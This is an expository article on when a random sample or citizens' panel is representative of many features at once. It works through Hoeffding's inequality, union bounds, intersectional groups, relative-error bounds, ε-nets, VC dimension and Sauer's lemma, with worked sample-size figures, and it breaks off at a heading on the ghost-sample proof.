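# Representative samples for many features at once: uniform convergence and its cost in sample size

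## What it means for a sample to be representative of a feature

A representative sample is a part of a population that can stand in for the whole. Pollsters question a thousand voters to learn what millions think, and governments convene citizens' assemblies, in which a hundred or so people chosen by lottery deliberate on behalf of a country. Statisticians can calculate how far a random sample is likely to stray from its population on a single characteristic, such as the share of women. The theory of uniform convergence extends that calculation to a whole family of characteristics. It gives conditions under which the same sample is probably close to its population on all of them at once, and it quantifies the sample size this requires.

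### Population, feature and error

A country has four million adults, half of them women, and its parliament wants a panel of 100 adults. A computer draws the panel so that every possible set of 100 adults is equally likely. The four million adults are the population, of size n, and the 100 drawn are the sample, of size k. A sample is also called a panel when its members will deliberate or decide.

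A feature is a function f that gives each member of the population a value between 0 and 1. For example, "is a woman" is 1 for women and 0 for everyone else. A feature that takes only the values 0 and 1 is called a group. Other features can take values in between, such as trust in the courts on a scale from 0 to 1, or age divided by 120. The population average of f is the sum of its values over all n members of the population, divided by n. The sample average is the sum of its values over the k members of the sample, divided by k. For a group, these averages are the shares of the population and of the sample that belong to the group.

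The error ε is the largest gap between the sample average and the population average that the organisers will tolerate. With ε = 0.05, a panel with 46 women passes, since its gap is 0.04, and a panel with 44 women fails. The failure probability δ is the largest chance they will accept of a gap bigger than ε. It describes the lottery rather than any one panel, and limits the fraction of all possible panels that fail.

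A sample is ε-representative of a family of features if, for every feature in the family, the sample average is within ε of the population average. If the family has only one feature, the sample is representative of that feature. Under this definition, a sample can only be representative with respect to particular features. *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis* (Ochsner, 2021) takes much the same view, based on survey practice. It treats representation as a property of the estimate, and the same data can be biased for one research question and sound for another.

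### Older senses of the word

Most writers have called samples "representative" without saying what they are representative of. In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on what people meant by "representative sampling", and Ochsner's account of them lists six main senses. Some writers use the word to praise their data without giving evidence. Others mean that no selective forces were at work, that the sample is a miniature of the population, that it consists of typical or ideal cases, or that it includes at least one member from every part of the population, in any proportion. The sixth sense is a vague term that the writer later makes precise. Kruskal and Mosteller accepted only this last sense, and only for probability sampling with a clearly described procedure. They found three further variants of it in the statistical literature,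 where the confusion was worse than in newspapers. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, pair the absence of selective forces with probability sampling, the miniature with quotas, and typical cases with deliberate selection. The word is still commonly used as praise. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, quote the documentation of a dataset built from Wikipedia passages, which calls it "representative of all the possible temporal-sensitive information".

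Survey sampling began with the idea that a representative sample is a miniature of the population. Anders Kiaer, who directed Norway's statistical bureau in the 1890s, described a representative investigation as a photograph of the original in its true proportions. According to O'Muircheartaigh, in *Balancing Statistical Theory, Sampling Concepts, and Practicality*, Kiaer also believed that a sample that matched the census on the variables the census recorded probably matched on others as well. But a complete miniature is out of reach. Ochsner repeats a calculation with eight ordinary variables, including sex, marital status, family size and region, whose values combine in 57,600 ways, so a sample with just one person for each combination would need 57,600 people. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call the hope of matching the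 population's proportions on every variable at once the "universal representativeness ideal" and judge it impossible.

Statisticians of the 1920s used the phrase "representative method" both for random selection and for purposive selection, in which the investigator picks units whose averages match known population averages. Neyman (1934) helped settle the debate in favour of random selection. Chasalow and Levy observe that Neyman also applied "representative" to the sampling method instead of the sample, so that a method could be representative if it performed well on average, even though one of its samples might look lopsided. *Sample representation in the social sciences*, a philosophical paper, still defends the other view, arguing that a representative sample is one balanced on all relevant features.

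### Fair on average, close on one feature, close on all of them

When somebody calls a random panel representative, there are at least three things this could mean:

- Over many draws, every group gets its share of the seats on average.
- This draw is within ε of the population on one stated feature.
- This draw is within ε of the population on every feature of a stated family.

Teaching material often conflates these claims. Emory University's *Sampling and Statistics* compares sampling to tasting soup from a well-stirred pot and concludes that randomising gives a representative sample even for effects nobody was aware of. Its reason is that the sample looks like the population on average, which supports only the first claim. Macmillan's *Sampling and Sampling Error* defines a representative sample as one with all the population's attributes in the same proportions, which is the most extreme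 form of the third claim. By contrast, *Why Is Random Sampling Important?*, a page on the University of Texas site Common Mistakes in Using Statistics, lists "a random sample will be representative" as a myth, because chance can produce a very odd sample.

Giving every adult the same chance of a seat is fair on average to every group at once. That chance is k/n, which here is 1 in 40,000. A group's expected number of seats is the sum of its members' chances, so a group with m members can expect m × k/n seats. This holds for all 2ⁿ possible groups, including those nobody has thought to name. Conversely, a single person is a group of one, so if every group can expect m × k/n seats, every person has the chance k/n. Benadè, Gölz and Procaccia (2019) note this equivalence in *No Stratification Without Representation*, a paper on sortition (choosing people for a public task by lot).

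Giving everyone an equal chance of selection doesn't guarantee that the panel drawn will be representative. Suppose the organisers toss a coin and draw 100 women at random on heads, or 100 men on tails. With 2,000,000 women and 2,000,000 men in the population, each person's chance of a seat is ½ × 100/2,000,000, or 1 in 40,000. Every group still gets exactly its share on average, but every possible panel consists entirely of one sex.

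The ordinary lottery does much better, though it still misses often at this size. Benadè and colleagues give the variance of the number of seats that go to a group:

k × (m/n) × (1 − m/n) × (n − k)/(n − 1)

The number of women on the panel of 100 has a variance of almost exactly 25, so its standard deviation is 5 seats. About 27 percent of all possible panels have fewer than 45 or more than 55 women and so fail at ε = 0.05. About 3.5 percent have fewer than 40 or more than 60. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Frederick Stephan, who remarked in 1939 that hearing that errors even out in the long run is little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw".

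If a country convenes panels regularly, Benadè and colleagues argue, fairness on average ensures that each demographic group holds its share of power over time. It helps less with opinions on a question that only one panel considers. Ireland's parliament put the legal status of abortion to a single Citizens' Assembly of 99 members. If the draw had badly under-represented one side, over-representing that side in a later assembly on another topic would hardly have made up for it. Such opinions are also hidden features, which matter but which nobody knew or measured at the time of the draw, so the organisers cannot check whether the panel represents them.

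It is also impossible to tell from a finished panel whether the selection was fair on average. Schouten and colleagues face the same problem with survey response. Their strong definition of a representative response requires every person to have the same probability of answering. They concede that no one can test this, because each person either answers or does not, and only once. Their weaker definition concerns a single known variable and can be tested.

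### Hoeffding's inequality for one feature

How large must a sample be before it is probably close on one feature? Wassily Hoeffding gave a usable answer in 1963. In the form of Hoeffding's theorem (1963) that matters here, the k draws are independent and each value lies between 0 and 1. Then, for any ε greater than 0,

P(|sample average − population average| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2kε²)

To prove the bound, let D be the sum, over the k draws, of each value minus the population average, and let λ be a positive number. The sample average exceeds the population average by at least ε exactly when exp(λD) is at least exp(λkε). By Markov's inequality (a nonnegative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c), the probability of this is at most the mean of exp(λD) divided by exp(λkε). Because the draws are independent, the mean of exp(λD) is a product of k factors, one for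 each draw. Each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) because each value lies in an interval of length 1. The probability is therefore at most exp(kλ²/8 − λkε). Setting λ = 4ε minimizes this bound and gives exp(−2kε²). The same argument covers a sample average that is too low, and adding the two probabilities gives the factor 2.

A real lottery for a panel never seats the same person twice, so its draws are not independent, and the step with the product of k factors fails. Hoeffding fixed this in the same paper by showing that, for any convex function (one whose graph curves upward, as the exponential does), the mean of that function of the sum is no larger when drawing without replacement than with it. So the mean of exp(λD) has the same upper limit, and the rest of the proof still holds. Drawing without replacement keeps the sample closer to the population on average, because each woman who gets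 a seat leaves slightly fewer women in the pool, which tilts later draws back towards the population's share. This effect also produces the factor (n − k)/(n − 1) in the variance formula, which falls to zero when the sample is the whole population.

To find the sample size, set 2 exp(−2kε²) equal to δ and solve:

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.05 at 95 percent confidence, ln 40 is 3.689 and 2 × 0.05² is 0.005, so k must be at least 737.8, which means 738 people. The formula doesn't include the size of the population, so 738 is enough for four million adults or four hundred million. Fewer are enough in a small population. Serfling (1974) sharpened the bound for drawing without replacement by accounting for the fraction of the population in the sample. Under the sharper bound, a town of 2,000 adults needs a sample of 540, while a country of four million still needs 738.

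Increasing precision takes far more people than increasing confidence. Halving the error to 0.025 raises the required sample from 738 to 2,952 people, while going from 95 to 99 percent confidence raises it only to 1,060. For the panel of 100, the bound at ε = 0.05 is 1.21, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The smallest error the bound can guarantee for this panel at 95 percent confidence is about 0.136, or nearly 14 seats either way.

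The bound is also cautious. For a group that makes up half the population, the usual normal approximation requires about 385 people, roughly half of 738. Hoeffding's figure is higher because it is a strict bound that holds for any feature, however its values are spread. It holds even for features nobody has measured, so a random sample of 738 is probably close to the population on any given unmeasured feature. This is the sound part of a claim that Chasalow and Levy quote from the statistician Margaret Hogg, that only a random sample lets one argue from the features one has tested to those one cannot test. Matching the whole distribution of a quantity such as income is a stronger demand than matching its average, since it involves a separate feature for every income level.

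### The order of "for each" and "probably"

"Any given hidden feature" is easily misheard as "all hidden features". For a family of features, there are two guarantees one might want:

- Feature by feature: for each f in the family, the probability that the sample is within ε on f is at least 1 − δ.
- Simultaneous: the probability that the sample is within ε on every f in the family is at least 1 − δ.

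Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for each feature separately. A guarantee for all features at once implies these separate guarantees, but the converse is false. We can see this in a population of four people. Anna is a young woman from the city, Beth an older woman from the country, Carl a young man from the country and Dan an older man from the city. Half of them are women, half are young and half live in the city. A lottery picks two of the four, with all six pairs equally likely.

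| Sample | Women | Young | From the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Beth | 2 of 2: miss | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Anna, Carl | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2: miss | 1 of 2 |
| Anna, Dan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2: miss |
| Beth, Carl | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2: miss |
| Beth, Dan | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2: miss | 1 of 2 |
| Carl, Dan | 0 of 2: miss | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

In each column, four of the six pairs match the population exactly, so the sample is representative of any one feature with probability two thirds. But no row matches the population in all three columns, so the probability that the sample is representative of all three features is zero. This is because any two of these people are alike on exactly one feature, and a pair that is alike on a feature can't match the population, which is mixed on it.

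In practice, the difference matters when someone picks the feature after seeing the sample. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a feature fixed without looking at the draw. A critic who inspects the sample first will always find something wrong in the table, such as no men in one pair or nobody from the city in another. Only a simultaneous guarantee covers features picked this way, and then only those within the stated family. Uniform convergence is such a guarantee. *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as finding out when a single sample can estimate the averages of all the functions in a class, whatever population it comes from.

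The gap between the two guarantees depends on how the misses overlap. Suppose a sample has exactly a 5 percent chance of missing on each of 20 features. If the same samples miss on every feature, the chance of at least one miss is still 5 percent. If the misses are independent, it is 64 percent. If no sample misses on more than one feature, as in the table, it is 100 percent, so every possible sample misses on some feature. The feature-by-feature guarantee is the same in all three cases. The chance of at least one miss can never exceed the sum of the chances for each feature, which here is 20 times 5 percent, or 100 percent. This is called the union bound.

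## Many listed features: why sample size grows with the logarithm of their number

The organisers of a panel usually want it to match the country on more than one feature, such as sex, age band, region, schooling and the answers to a few dozen survey questions. If they list these features before the draw, the union bound turns Hoeffding's guarantee for each feature into a guarantee for all of them together. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so the increase is small.

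### From one feature to a list

Let M be the number of features on the list. For each feature, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error of ε or more to 2 exp(−2kε²). The probability that the sample misses on at least one feature is at most the sum of these M probabilities:

P(an error of ε or more on some feature) ≤ 2M exp(−2kε²)

To find the sample size, set the right-hand side equal to δ. Dividing by 2M and taking logarithms gives 2kε² = ln(2M/δ), and therefore

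k = ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

The formula holds however the features are related. Like Hoeffding's inequality, it also covers a lottery that never seats the same person twice.

Since ln(2M/δ) equals ln(2/δ) + ln M, a list of M features adds ln M/(2ε²) people to the sample size for a single feature. Seldin (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, derives the one-sided version for M prediction rules, where the feature attached to each rule is its loss on each case, and attributes the ln M term to considering M rules instead of one. Seldin compares the problem to choosing an archer by a single trial shot. The more poor archers take part, the more likely one is to hit the bullseye by luck. Similarly, a critic who searches a long list after the draw is more likely to find a feature on which the sample is off, and the ln M term accounts for that search.

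The table gives the sample size for an error of 0.05 and the error bound for a panel of 100, both with δ = 0.05. Solving the formula for ε gives the error bound, ε = √(ln(2M/δ)/(2k)).

| Features on the list | People needed for an error of 0.05 | Error guaranteed for a panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 738 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1,199 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 1,419 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,501 | 0.30 |

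Each time the list gets ten times longer, the sample needs about 460 more people. A million features require 3,501 people, less than five times as many as one feature. For a single feature, a sample of 3,501 would bring the error down to 2.3 points, so covering a million features takes about as many people as halving the error on one. The guarantee is weak for a panel of 100, though, because with 30 features on the list it allows a group that makes up half the population anywhere from 31 to 69 seats.

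For a small population, the formula can give a sample size larger than the population itself. With 1,000 features it gives 2,120 people, which is too many for a town of 2,000 adults. Serfling's correction for drawing without replacement reduces the required sample to 1,030. Bardenet and Maillard (2013), in *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement*, sharpened that correction slightly for samples larger than half the population.

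The organisers can divide the failure probability δ among the features however they like, as long as the parts add up to no more than δ and are fixed before the draw. Suppose they care most about ten features but also have a million others on file, and they draw 2,000 people. With equal parts, the guaranteed error is 6.6 points on every feature. If the ten share half of δ and the million share the other half, the error on the ten falls to 4.1 points, while the error on the others rises only to 6.7. Seldin calls this a weighted union bound. It also works for an infinite list of features. If the feature in position j gets δ/(j(j+1)), the parts add up to δ, although the guaranteed error grows with j.

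### Why the logarithm is unavoidable

The union bound adds up the probabilities of the separate misses as if no two ever occurred in the same sample. It is still nearly exact when the misses are independent and the sum is small. If the sum is 5 percent, for example, the chance of at least one miss is about 4.9 percent.

In a very large population where each person has tossed a fair coin for every feature, each feature splits the population in half and is unrelated to the others. A sample of 738 misses any one of these features by 5 points or more with a probability of about 0.7 percent. With 1,000 features, it misses about seven on average, and the chance that it misses none is less than one in a thousand. By the normal approximation, 385 people are enough for one such feature, 784 for ten, about 1,640 for 1,000 and about 2,970 for a million. The union bound gives a sample size nearly twice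 what is necessary for one feature, but only about 18 percent larger than necessary for a million. Most of the excess comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

Cohen and Kontorovich (2022) prove in *Local Glivenko-Cantelli* that no alternative to the sample average can avoid the logarithm. Their argument uses M independent yes/no features. All but one have a share of exactly one half, and the odd one has a share of one half plus α. If a method estimates every share with an error below α/2, its estimates identify the odd feature. Picking out one possibility among M takes information proportional to ln M, and each person drawn supplies at most about 9α². The sample must therefore contain on the order of ln M/α² people. The constants in their theorem are far too small for planning a real sample.

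### Features that overlap

Lists of real features contain a lot of repetition. In a population where everybody is either a woman or a man, a sample that gets the share of women wrong gets the share of men wrong by the same amount. Cohen and Kontorovich point out that if all the features on a list are identical, the largest error is the error on one of them, however long the list. Seldin makes the same point about prediction rules. Similar rules tend to do well by chance on the same samples, so the variety of the rules matters more than their number.

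Near-duplicate features also need a smaller sample than their number suggests. For example, a million yes/no features might fall into ten clusters of 100,000, each with a representative that every other feature in the cluster disagrees with about at most one person in a thousand. The formula for a million unrelated features gives a sample size of 3,501 people. Instead, we can split the tolerated error of 5 points into 3.8 points for the ten representatives and 1.2 points for the differences between the other features and their representatives, and divide δ equally between these two parts. The union bound then requires 2,315 people for the representatives.

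The differences need a better tool than Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the fact that they are almost always zero. Bardenet and Maillard give Bernstein's inequality for drawing without replacement. It takes into account the variance σ² of the feature as well as the width w of the interval that contains its values:

P(sample average − population average ≥ t) ≤ exp(−kt² / (2σ² + (2/3)wt))

A difference takes the values −1, 0 and 1, so w is 2, and its variance is at most 0.001. With t = 0.012, the union bound over a million differences, in both directions, requires 2,275 people. The same 2,315 people are therefore enough for everything, which reduces the sample by about a third. If the features in a cluster differed on one person in a hundred, the reduction would be much smaller.

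*Correlated Binomial Process* (Blanchard, Cohen and Kontorovich, 2024) proves that no pattern of dependence among yes/no features raises the expected largest error on the list by more than a constant factor above its value for independent features with the same shares. It also proves that negative correlation between every pair of features lowers this expected error by at most a factor of four compared with independence. Any larger reduction must therefore come from features that rise and fall together.

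Blanchard and colleagues show that, in general, the organisers can't tell from a table of correlations how much smaller their sample can be. They construct two infinite lists of features that agree on every pairwise correlation, and even on every relation among three features at a time. As the sample grows, the largest error shrinks to zero on one list but approaches one half on the other. Their paper leaves open how to tell in general for which lists the error shrinks to zero.

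### Intersections of attributes

Organisers often know a few attributes of each person and want the panel to match on their combinations too, such as women under 30 who rent their homes. Such a group is called a conjunction, and it consists of everybody who meets a set of conditions at once. With 20 yes/no attributes, a conjunction can require a yes, require a no or leave the attribute out for each one, so there are 3²⁰ conjunctions, or about 3.49 billion. This includes the one that leaves out every attribute and so contains the whole population. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) gives the general number of groups for p attributes of K values each as the sum of C(p, j) × K^j for j from 1 to p, where C(p, j) is the number of ways to choose j attributes out of p. The sum equals (K + 1)^p − 1.

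In a country of four million adults, that is more than 870 groups for every adult. Yet the logarithm of 3²⁰ is only 20 × ln 3, or about 22. For an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the union bound gives

k = (20 ln 3 + ln 40) / (2 × 0.1²) = 1,283.1

so 1,284 people are enough. Each further attribute triples the number of groups but adds only 55 people. At an error of 0.05, the sample is 5,133 people, and each further attribute adds about 220. The count of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, while the sample size grows in a straight line.

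Research on fairness to many groups relies on this logarithmic growth. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) cites the exponential number of subgroups formed from race, sex and age as the reason to look for methods whose sample size is logarithmic in the number of groups. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) considers all subgroups formed from protected attributes such as race or sex, and compares two populations by the subgroup whose share differs most between them. It proves that a sample size on the order of the number of attributes is enough to estimate this largest difference.

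Even with the logarithm, the required sample becomes too large if we allow every way of combining attributes. Twenty yes/no attributes sort people into 2²⁰ cells, or 1,048,576. If a group can be any collection of cells, there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 groups. The logarithm of that number is about 727,000, so by the formula, an error of 0.1 requires a sample of 36 million people, nine times the population of the country.

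### What an error of five points means for a small group

An allowed error of 5 points is too loose for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. A panel of 100 passes with no members of the group, an error of 1 point, and also with six, which is six times the group's share. A random panel of 100 includes one member on average, but it includes none with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

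This makes the guarantee for 3.49 billion groups much less informative. Suppose each of the 20 attributes splits the population in half, independently of the others. A conjunction of three attributes then contains one eighth of the population, and a conjunction of four contains one sixteenth. At an error of 0.1, a group with a share below 10 percent can be absent from the sample without violating the guarantee. The guarantee therefore ensures the presence of only the 9,920 conjunctions of one, two or three attributes. For the rest, it only prevents gross over-representation.

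A modest sample can also be enough for a long list of rare features, because an estimate of zero is nearly right for most of them. Cohen and Kontorovich study independent yes/no features with shares of at most one half, ordered from most common to rarest. For a large sample of size k, the expected largest error is of the order of √(S/k), where S is the largest value of p_j × ln(j + 1) and p_j is the share of the feature in position j. If p_j is 1/(j + 1), then S is about 0.37, so a large sample gives a small expected largest error even though the list is infinite. Blanchard and Voráček (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Local Glivenko-Cantelli*, worked out how the error behaves at every sample size.

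For small groups, a more useful standard is relative error. Let τ be the largest tolerated error as a fraction of the group's own share. With τ = 0.2, a group of 1 percent must have between 0.8 and 1.2 percent of the sample. The Chernoff bound, which *Dynamic Combinatorial Assignment* (2023) lists among its tools, applies directly. If the expected number of sample members from the group is μ and τ is less than 1, then

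- P(the number is at least (1 + τ)μ) ≤ exp(−μτ²/3)
- P(the number is at most (1 − τ)μ) ≤ exp(−μτ²/2)

Since μ is k times the group's share, both probabilities are at most exp(−kpτ²/3) for a group with a share of p or more. Adding up both directions over M such groups gives

k = 3 ln(2M/δ) / (τ²p)

For one group of 1 percent with τ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the required sample is 27,667 people. For 1,000 groups of at least 1 percent, it is 79,475. Hoeffding's inequality would require 461,110 people for the single group at the same tolerance of 0.2 percentage points, because it allows for a feature that varies as much as a coin toss. A rare feature varies much less. *Carnival of Samplings* (Har-Peled, 2009) explains the saving in the same way. An error of p ordinarily takes a sample of roughly 1/p², while relative accuracy τ for groups of share p or more takes roughly 1/(τ²p).

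The minimum share p can't be dropped. One person in a country of four million is a group with a share of 1 in 4,000,000. In a sample of k people, this group's share is either 0 or 1/k, and neither is within 20 percent of the true share unless the sample includes most of the country. *Relative (p,ε)-Approximations in Geometry* (2009) notes that if the rule for its own samples applied to groups of every size, a group that the sample missed would have to be empty in the population too, and in general only sampling the whole population could guarantee that.

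The same difficulty arises when estimating something within a group. Suppose the organisers draw 2,120 people and want to know what fraction of a 1 percent group supports a proposal. The sample contains about 21 members of the group, and Hoeffding's inequality with k = 21 guarantees an error of only about 30 points. *Multi-group learning* looks for one prediction rule that works well within every group, and what can be learned about each group likewise depends on how many of its members are in the sample. The error bounds in *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) have the sample size times the group's share in the denominator. The definition in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (2021) guarantees good predictions only for groups with at least a minimum share γ, using a sample size that is polynomial in 1/γ and in the logarithm of the number of groups.

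### Presence and proportion

Sometimes the organisers only want each group to have at least one member on the panel, so that somebody can speak from its experience. Presence is much cheaper than proportion. If a group has a share of at least p, each draw misses it with probability at most 1 − p, and all k draws miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^k, which is at most exp(−pk). By the union bound, the chance of missing at least one of M such groups is at most M exp(−pk). Setting this equal to δ gives

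k = ln(M/δ) / p

For 1,000 groups of at least 5 percent each and δ = 0.05, a random sample of 199 people is enough to include a member of every group. Matching the same groups' proportions to within 5 points takes 2,120. Mustafa and Varadarajan (2017) cover both goals in *Epsilon-Approximations & Epsilon-Nets*, a handbook chapter on sampling in geometry. A sample that contains a member of every group with a share of at least ε is an ε-net, and one that is within ε on every group's share is an ε-approximation. For a finite family, the required size grows with 1/ε for an ε-net and with 1/ε² for an ε-approximation. The sizes differ because the chance that every draw misses a group falls exponentially as the sample grows, while the random error in a group's share shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

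| Goal for 1,000 groups (δ = 0.05) | Groups of at least 5% | Groups of at least 1% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one member of each | 199 | 991 |
| Each share within 5 points | 2,120 | 2,120 |
| Each share within a fifth of its true value | 15,895 | 79,475 |

The middle row is the same for both group sizes because absolute error is not measured relative to a group's size. For groups of 1 percent, a sample of 2,120 is more than enough for presence, but the middle row's guarantee does not cover presence.

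No method can guarantee presence with fewer than about 1/p people, since 20 separate groups of 5 percent need at least 20 members, one from each. A lottery needs more because it keeps drawing from groups that are already represented. It takes 72 draws on average to reach all 20 groups, and the formula gives 120 draws for a 95 percent probability of doing so. A proof about learning in *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) uses the fact that seeing all of K equally likely points takes on the order of K log K draws. So for random samples, the size needed for presence also includes a logarithmic factor.

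With 100 seats, the formula guarantees a seat to one group chosen in advance if it makes up at least 3 percent of the population. For 1,000 groups at once, the threshold is 9.9 percent. A panel can't have a seat for every combination of even a few features. Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, count more than 700 groups from six features with three values each. For permanent assemblies with rotating members, they propose giving small groups their seats over time. In their example, four groups make up one half, one quarter, one eighth and one eighth of the population, and each panel has four seats. The two largest groups get two seats and one seat on every panel, and the two smallest take turns in the last seat.

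## Infinitely many features: VC dimension and uniform convergence

The union bound requires a finite number of features, but some families are infinite. "Aged 40 or under" is one feature, "aged 40 years and a day or under" is another, and there is one for every possible age. The formula for M features depends on the logarithm of M, so it gives no finite sample size when M is infinite. For ages, though, a sample of 738 is enough, the same size as before.

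### Every age at once

Suppose the organisers want their sample to match the country's whole age distribution. For every age t, the share of the sample aged t or under must be within 5 percentage points of the country's share. We call the group of people aged t or under a "threshold".

If no two of the four million adults were born at the same instant, the thresholds form 4,000,001 different groups, counting the empty one. By the union bound, a sample of 3,779 people is enough for all of them. For a country of four hundred million, the bound requires 4,700, so the sample size depends on the population size again.

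Neighbouring age thresholds define almost the same group, and the union bound doesn't use this overlap. Line up the country's adults by age and cut the line into 100 blocks of 1 percent each. Two blocks meet at 99 ages. Suppose that, at each of these ages, the share of people that age or under in the sample is within 4 points of the share in the country. Any other age t lies between two neighbouring ages of the 99, so the share of people aged t or under lies between the shares at those two ages, in both the sample and the country. The two shares differ by only 1 point in the country, so the sample is within 5 points at t as well. Covering 99 groups at an error of 0.04 takes 2,589 people, however large the population.

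Valery Glivenko and Francesco Cantelli proved in 1933 that the largest gap over all thresholds shrinks to zero with probability 1 as independent draws continue, whatever the distribution. Alon and colleagues note that some writers call this the Fundamental Theorem of Mathematical Statistics, because it lets us estimate an entire distribution without assuming anything about its shape. The theorem gives no rate. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz supplied one in 1956, and in 1990 Pascal Massart found the best constant, which Birnbaum and McCarty had conjectured in 1958:

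P(the gap exceeds ε at some age) ≤ 2 exp(−2kε²)

This bound is identical to Hoeffding's bound for a single feature, so 738 people are enough for every age at once, at an error of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the inequality to draw a band around the sample's curve that probably contains the population's entire curve.

A sample of 738 people is about twice as large as needed for a single group, but all ages together require the full 738. In a large population where ages do not repeat, Nikolai Smirnov's 1944 limit formula implies that just under 5 percent of samples of this size are off by more than 5 points at some age. Hoeffding's formula overestimates the sample needed for one feature by enough to cover all the thresholds.

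*A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (Reeve, 2024) removes a restriction on the failure probability from Massart's one-sided bound and adds a version for part of the age range. With 738 people, the one-sided bound is 4.5 points over all ages. It falls to 2.8 points over the youngest tenth of the population, because a small group's share varies less from sample to sample.

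The share of people in an age band, older than s and no older than t, is the difference between two threshold shares, so its error is at most twice the largest threshold error. A sample of 2,952 people is enough to match every age band within 5 points.

These results assume independent draws. By Hoeffding's comparison, the expected largest error is no greater in a lottery that never picks anyone twice, because the largest error is a convex function of the individual errors.

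### Shattering and VC dimension

In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) identified what thresholds have that other infinite families of groups may lack. They wanted to judge the probabilities of a whole class of events from a single sample. They had a draft of the result in July 1966 and announced it in 1968.

Their answer depends on how many ways the groups in a family can split a few people. A family shatters a set of people if, for every subset, some group in the family contains everyone in that subset and nobody else from the set. A set of m people has 2^m subsets, including the empty one and the whole set, so the family must split it in 2^m ways. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the family shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size. To prove that the VC dimension is at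 least d, it is enough to find one shattered set of size d, but proving that it is at most d requires showing that the family shatters no set of size d + 1.

Thresholds shatter any single person, since t can be above or below that person's age. They do not shatter two people. For example, with ages 30 and 50, no threshold contains the 50-year-old alone. Their VC dimension is therefore 1. Age bands have VC dimension 2, because no band contains the youngest and the oldest of three people without the one in between.

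| Family of groups | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Aged t or under, for every t | 1 |
| Age bands | 2 |
| Conjunctions of q yes/no attributes | q |
| Points systems on q numerical attributes | q + 1 |
| A range for each of q numerical attributes | 2q |
| Convex regions in a plane of two attributes | infinite |

A points system multiplies each person's age, income and other numerical attributes by fixed weights, adds up the results and admits everybody above a cut-off. The people it admits lie in a half-space, the part of the space of attributes on one side of a flat boundary. With two attributes, the boundary is a straight line. A line can split three people who are not in a row in all eight possible ways, but no four people can be split in all sixteen. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates that one from the rest. If the four form a quadrilateral,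 no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. For q attributes, the VC dimension is q + 1, which Mustafa and Varadarajan derive from Radon's lemma, by which any q + 2 points can be split into two parts that no flat boundary separates.

Conjunctions on q attributes can shatter q people if each person lacks exactly one attribute, a different one for each person. To exclude any group of them, a conjunction can require the attributes that the group lacks. Conjunctions cannot shatter q + 1 people when q is at least 2. If they did, then for each person some conjunction would include all the others but not that person, so it would contain a condition that only that person fails. These q + 1 conditions concern only q attributes, so two of them concern the same attribute. Those two cannot be the same condition, because a different person fails each, and they cannot be opposites, because a third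 person would have to meet both. With 20 attributes, d is therefore 20, while the logarithm of the number of conjunctions is about 22. The VC dimension saves little on a family this small, but it also applies to points systems, of which there are infinitely many.

The infinite case in the table arises because, for any number of people on a circle, the polygon with any subset of them as its corners contains that subset and none of the others. Limiting polygons to r corners makes the dimension finite, and the University of Washington's lecture notes give it as 2r + 1. Mustafa and Varadarajan also report that combining groups keeps the dimension finite. If the original groups have dimension d and every new group comes from r of them by the same sequence of unions, intersections and differences, the new dimension is at most of order d × r log r.

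### Sauer's lemma

A family with a finite VC dimension can split a large set of people in surprisingly few ways. If S(m) is the largest number of different subsets that its groups cut out of m people, then

S(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

and for m of at least d the right-hand side is at most (em/d)^d, where e is about 2.718. This is Sauer's lemma, named after Norbert Sauer, although Vapnik and Chervonenkis and also Saharon Shelah proved versions of it.

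By the lemma, age bands can pick out at most 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 subsets of 10 people of different ages. They pick out exactly 56, counting the empty set and the 55 runs of people consecutive in age. For 20 people of different ages, they pick out 211 of 1,048,576 subsets. Points systems on two attributes have d = 3, so the lemma gives a bound of 176 subsets for 10 people, but these systems never pick out more than 92.

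The proof removes one person, say Zoe, from the m. The number of subsets the family cuts out among the other m − 1 people is at most the limit for m − 1. Some of these subsets occur both with and without Zoe, and each of those adds one to the count for all m people. The subsets that occur both ways cannot shatter d of the other people, because the family would then shatter d + 1 people, those d and Zoe. Their number is therefore at most the limit for m − 1 people and dimension d − 1. So the limit for (m, d) is at most the limit for (m − 1, d) plus the limit for (m − 1, d − 1), a recurrence that Bloch also uses in lecture slides. The sum of binomial coefficients follows the same rule, by Pascal's triangle.

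Either a family cuts out all 2^m subsets of some set of m points, for every m, or the largest number of subsets it cuts out of any m points grows no faster than a fixed power of m.

### The ghost-sample proof

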